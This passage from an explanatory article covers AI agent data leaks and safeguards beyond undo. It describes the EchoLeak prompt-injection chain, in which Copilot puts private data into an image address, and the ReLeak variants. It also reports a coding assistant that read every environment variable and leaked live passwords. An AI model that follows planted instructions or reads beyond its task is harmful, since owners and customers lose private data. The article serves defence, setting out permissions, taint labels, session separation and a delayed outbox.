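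3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts some of the private material into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The user's program loads the image automatically. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the program trusts, and the data leaves with it.

Copilot changes no data at any step, so a change log would have stayed empty and restoring a checkpoint would not have helped. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it before it became public in June 2025. Later analyses found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

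The fourth step can leak data even though the program is only fetching an image, which looks like reading. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why. To load a page or an image, a program sends its full address to the site, and sites commonly log the addresses they receive. If the address contains a customer's phone number, the site's owner now has the number, even if no page exists at that address. This is why Waghmare and Sufi's session guard caught more attacks than a plain read/write rule.

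Willison observed that vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the route the data took, which may leave other routes open. In *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Underhill (2026) reported a further leak in June that needed one click from the user. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) then described three more that needed no clicks. In those, data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code, and Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

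ReLeak reports no known real attack that used its technique. This is less reassuring for a leak than for a deletion, because the victim of a leak still has every file and may never notice.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also leak data by reading more than it needs. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review. The assistant read all the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep credentials, and leaked live passwords. Part of the evidence is the agent's own admission, which is as weak here as it was in the PocketOS case. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes agents' screenshots that exposed companies' data.

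Unless the model runs on the owner's own computers, reading also sends the data to whoever runs it. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing a fake secret such as a cloud credential or a unique web address. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that outsiders later opened some of the addresses and used some of the credentials. Each secret went to only one provider, so its use showed which provider it had leaked from. Faisal (2026) writes in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that intruders had breached three providers without their knowledge and that resellers had logged prompts. The risk therefore depends partly on which company the owner buys access from.

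### What remains after a restore

Suppose the booking company's agent also emailed the three wrongly removed customers to say that their accounts were closed. An employee restores all three rows and their bookings the next morning, but the customers still have the emails. The father, who has a trip in March, may already have bought another ticket, and a correction email wouldn't refund it.

Other effects can also outlast a repair:

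| Effect | Available repair | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published password | Replace the password | Whatever a stranger did with it first |
| Published passport number | Take the page down | Copies that other people made |
| Sent email | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did in between |
| Settled payment | Ask the recipient to return it | Fees, or the whole loss if the recipient refuses |
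| Physical action | Reverse the setting or movement | Spoiled goods or an injury |
| Outage | Restore the service | Lost sales and missed trips |

The usual undo may not protect a secret once it has been published. If an agent commits a password to a public Git project, `git revert` adds a new commit without the password but leaves the old commit readable. The owner has to replace the password first and then clean up the history, and some leaked data, such as a passport number, is much harder to replace than a password.

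A very small change in data can have physical effects. An agent that controls a cold store might overwrite the target temperature. A change log can restore the old value in a second, but food that thawed overnight is still spoiled. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to physical state in R3, their class for effects that are hard to recover from, even when the command has an obvious opposite.

An outage has a cost even if the owner recovers all the data. PocketOS got everything back, but only after rental offices had spent a Saturday without their records. The length of an outage is the sum of four times:

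outage = noticing + deciding + restoring + checking

Say the booking company needs 10 minutes to notice that its customer table is empty, 30 minutes to decide what to do, 180 minutes to restore the table and 20 minutes to check it, for a total outage of four hours. If the restore were ten times faster, the outage would still last 78 minutes. Soft deletion can cause a small outage too, because an archived customer can't log in even though the row is safe.

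### Limiting what the agent can read

The booking company can divide read permission by sensitivity. If its customer table also holds dates of birth and passport numbers, an administrator can withhold both columns:

```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON customers FROM agent_read, agent_edit;
GRANT SELECT (id, name, email, phone, archived_at)
  ON customers TO agent_read, agent_edit;
```

The first command is necessary because a permission on the whole table covers every column. Revoking SELECT on the passport column alone would have no effect.

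The agent can no longer leak passport numbers, but it still needs email addresses and phone numbers to find duplicates. It may also make more mistakes, because it can't see the dates of birth that would have distinguished the father from the son. A database function could compare the dates and tell the agent only whether they match, but someone has to write one for each sensitive comparison.

*Parallax* proposes sensitivity labels that follow the data. When an agent reads a file of credentials, the system labels the contents and blocks any attempt to send them out, even many steps later. But a model can reword what it has read, and software can't easily tell whether a new sentence contains the secret. The safe choice is to label everything the agent writes after reading the file, but that would also block many harmless messages.

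In its default configuration, the Parallax system blocked 98.9% of 280 test attacks of several kinds. Willison regards even 95% as a failing grade in web security. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is about 51%. At 1.1%, the rate at which attacks got past Parallax, it takes 63 attempts to reach 50%. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it.

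### Separating reading from sending

Another defence is to remove tools that can send data out from any session that has read private data. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol's blog argues that the risk depends on the whole session, because users combine tools from several servers. A tool that searches emails is much more dangerous alongside a tool that can send their contents elsewhere.

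The booking company could split its job into two sessions. The first reads the customer table, has no email or web tools, and produces 40 pairs of customer numbers. The second can send notices only through a tool that takes a customer number and the name of a prewritten message. The tool looks up the address itself, so the agent can't send the customer list to a stranger, though it can still send the wrong message to the wrong customer.

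Some jobs can't be divided this way. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read untrusted text, look up private records and reply. Even after tools are removed, data can leak by other routes. In EchoLeak, the data leaked when the user's program displayed an image, rather than through one of the agent's tools. One of the routes in ReLeak bypassed a documented block on outbound traffic. The protocol's blog post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee, but the owner has to test those too.

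For agents that need the web, OpenAI checks each address before the agent loads it. A separate program with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public addresses. The agent can automatically load any address in the index, since such an address is unlikely to contain one user's private data. For any other address, the agent has to find another site or the user sees a warning. A list of trusted sites would protect users less, because a trusted site may redirect the request to an attacker's site.

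This check covers only data in the address. A page in the index can still contain an attacker's instructions, and an agent's choice between two public pages can reveal a little information to someone who runs both. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a related safeguard that either blocks a transmission or shows the user the information to be sent and asks for confirmation. Seeing the information gives the user more to base a decision on than seeing only the command.

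### An outbox with a delay

An email is easy to cancel before it goes out. The booking company could replace its email tool with one that puts messages in an outbox:

1. The agent adds a row to an `outbox` table with the customer's number, the message and the job's identifier. It has no permission to change the row afterwards.
2. A trigger sets the sending time to 24 hours later.
3. During those 24 hours, an employee can read the message and cancel it. Restoring an archived customer automatically cancels that customer's messages from the same job.
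4. A separate program sends the remaining messages. Only this program holds the email system's credential.

The cancellation for the father could be:

```sql
UPDATE outbox SET cancelled_at = now()
  WHERE customer_id = 2210 AND job = 881
    AND sent_at IS NULL;
```

If PostgreSQL reports zero changed rows, the message may already have gone, and the employee has to consider sending a correction. If nobody has cancelled the message, the sending program should fill in `sent_at` just before handing it to the email system. Otherwise an employee could cancel a message that was already on its way. If the program crashes after filling in `sent_at` but before handing over the message, the message stays unsent, which is usually the better error.

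A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. In the grace-period example, mistakes took 5 days to find on average. With the same exponential distribution, people would notice 0.8% of mistakes within a one-hour delay and 18% within a 24-hour delay. Catching more would require an employee to approve each draft, and the employee might do so as carelessly as people approve permission prompts.

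Delaying the email also has a drawback for the three customers, because the email is probably the first sign they will get that something is wrong. Instead of announcing that an account is closed, the email could say that the company plans to merge two accounts on 30 January and ask the customer to reply if the accounts belong to different people. A reply would help the company find its mistake before the purge.

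Payments can wait in a similar queue until a set date. A web request usually can't wait, because the agent needs the page to continue. A notice about a cancelled flight can't wait either, because it would be useless a day later.

### Does undo lead owners to allow too much?

Owners who overestimate how much harm undo prevents may allow agents too many unsupervised actions. Suppose undo removes 90% of the harm from an agent's mistakes. The owner could then allow ten times as many unsupervised actions with the same expected harm as before undo was added. If the owner believes the figure is 99% and allows a hundred times as many, the expected harm is ten times what it was without undo.

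There is some evidence that agents get more freedom when their actions can be undone. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't check edits to project files because the user can review them through version control. But the product's developers made that decision, so it doesn't show how owners behave.

Even a careful owner could give an agent too much freedom by trusting the draft registry's "restorable" labels, nearly all of which the reviewer rejected. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command doesn't by itself justify letting an agent act alone.

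None of this measures whether owners loosen permissions after they gain an undo feature. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API in spring 2026, so it could compare the permissions customers gave their agents before and after. The comparison would need a control group, because agents also improved during that time.

Some owners may give an agent broad permissions whether or not they can undo its actions. Many Claude Code users choose the mode that skips every check, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many of them had backups. For owners who would have allowed as much anyway, undo reduces harm without leading them to allow more. The more serious problem is that this mode allows every kind of action at once. A user who turns it on because Git can restore the files also lets the agent send emails that nobody can recall.

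An owner can avoid this by tying each permission to the safeguard that covers it. At the booking company, the agent could archive customers without approval only while the change log passes a daily restore test. If the test failed, a program would revoke the permission to archive until someone repaired the log. The agent could send messages only through the outbox.
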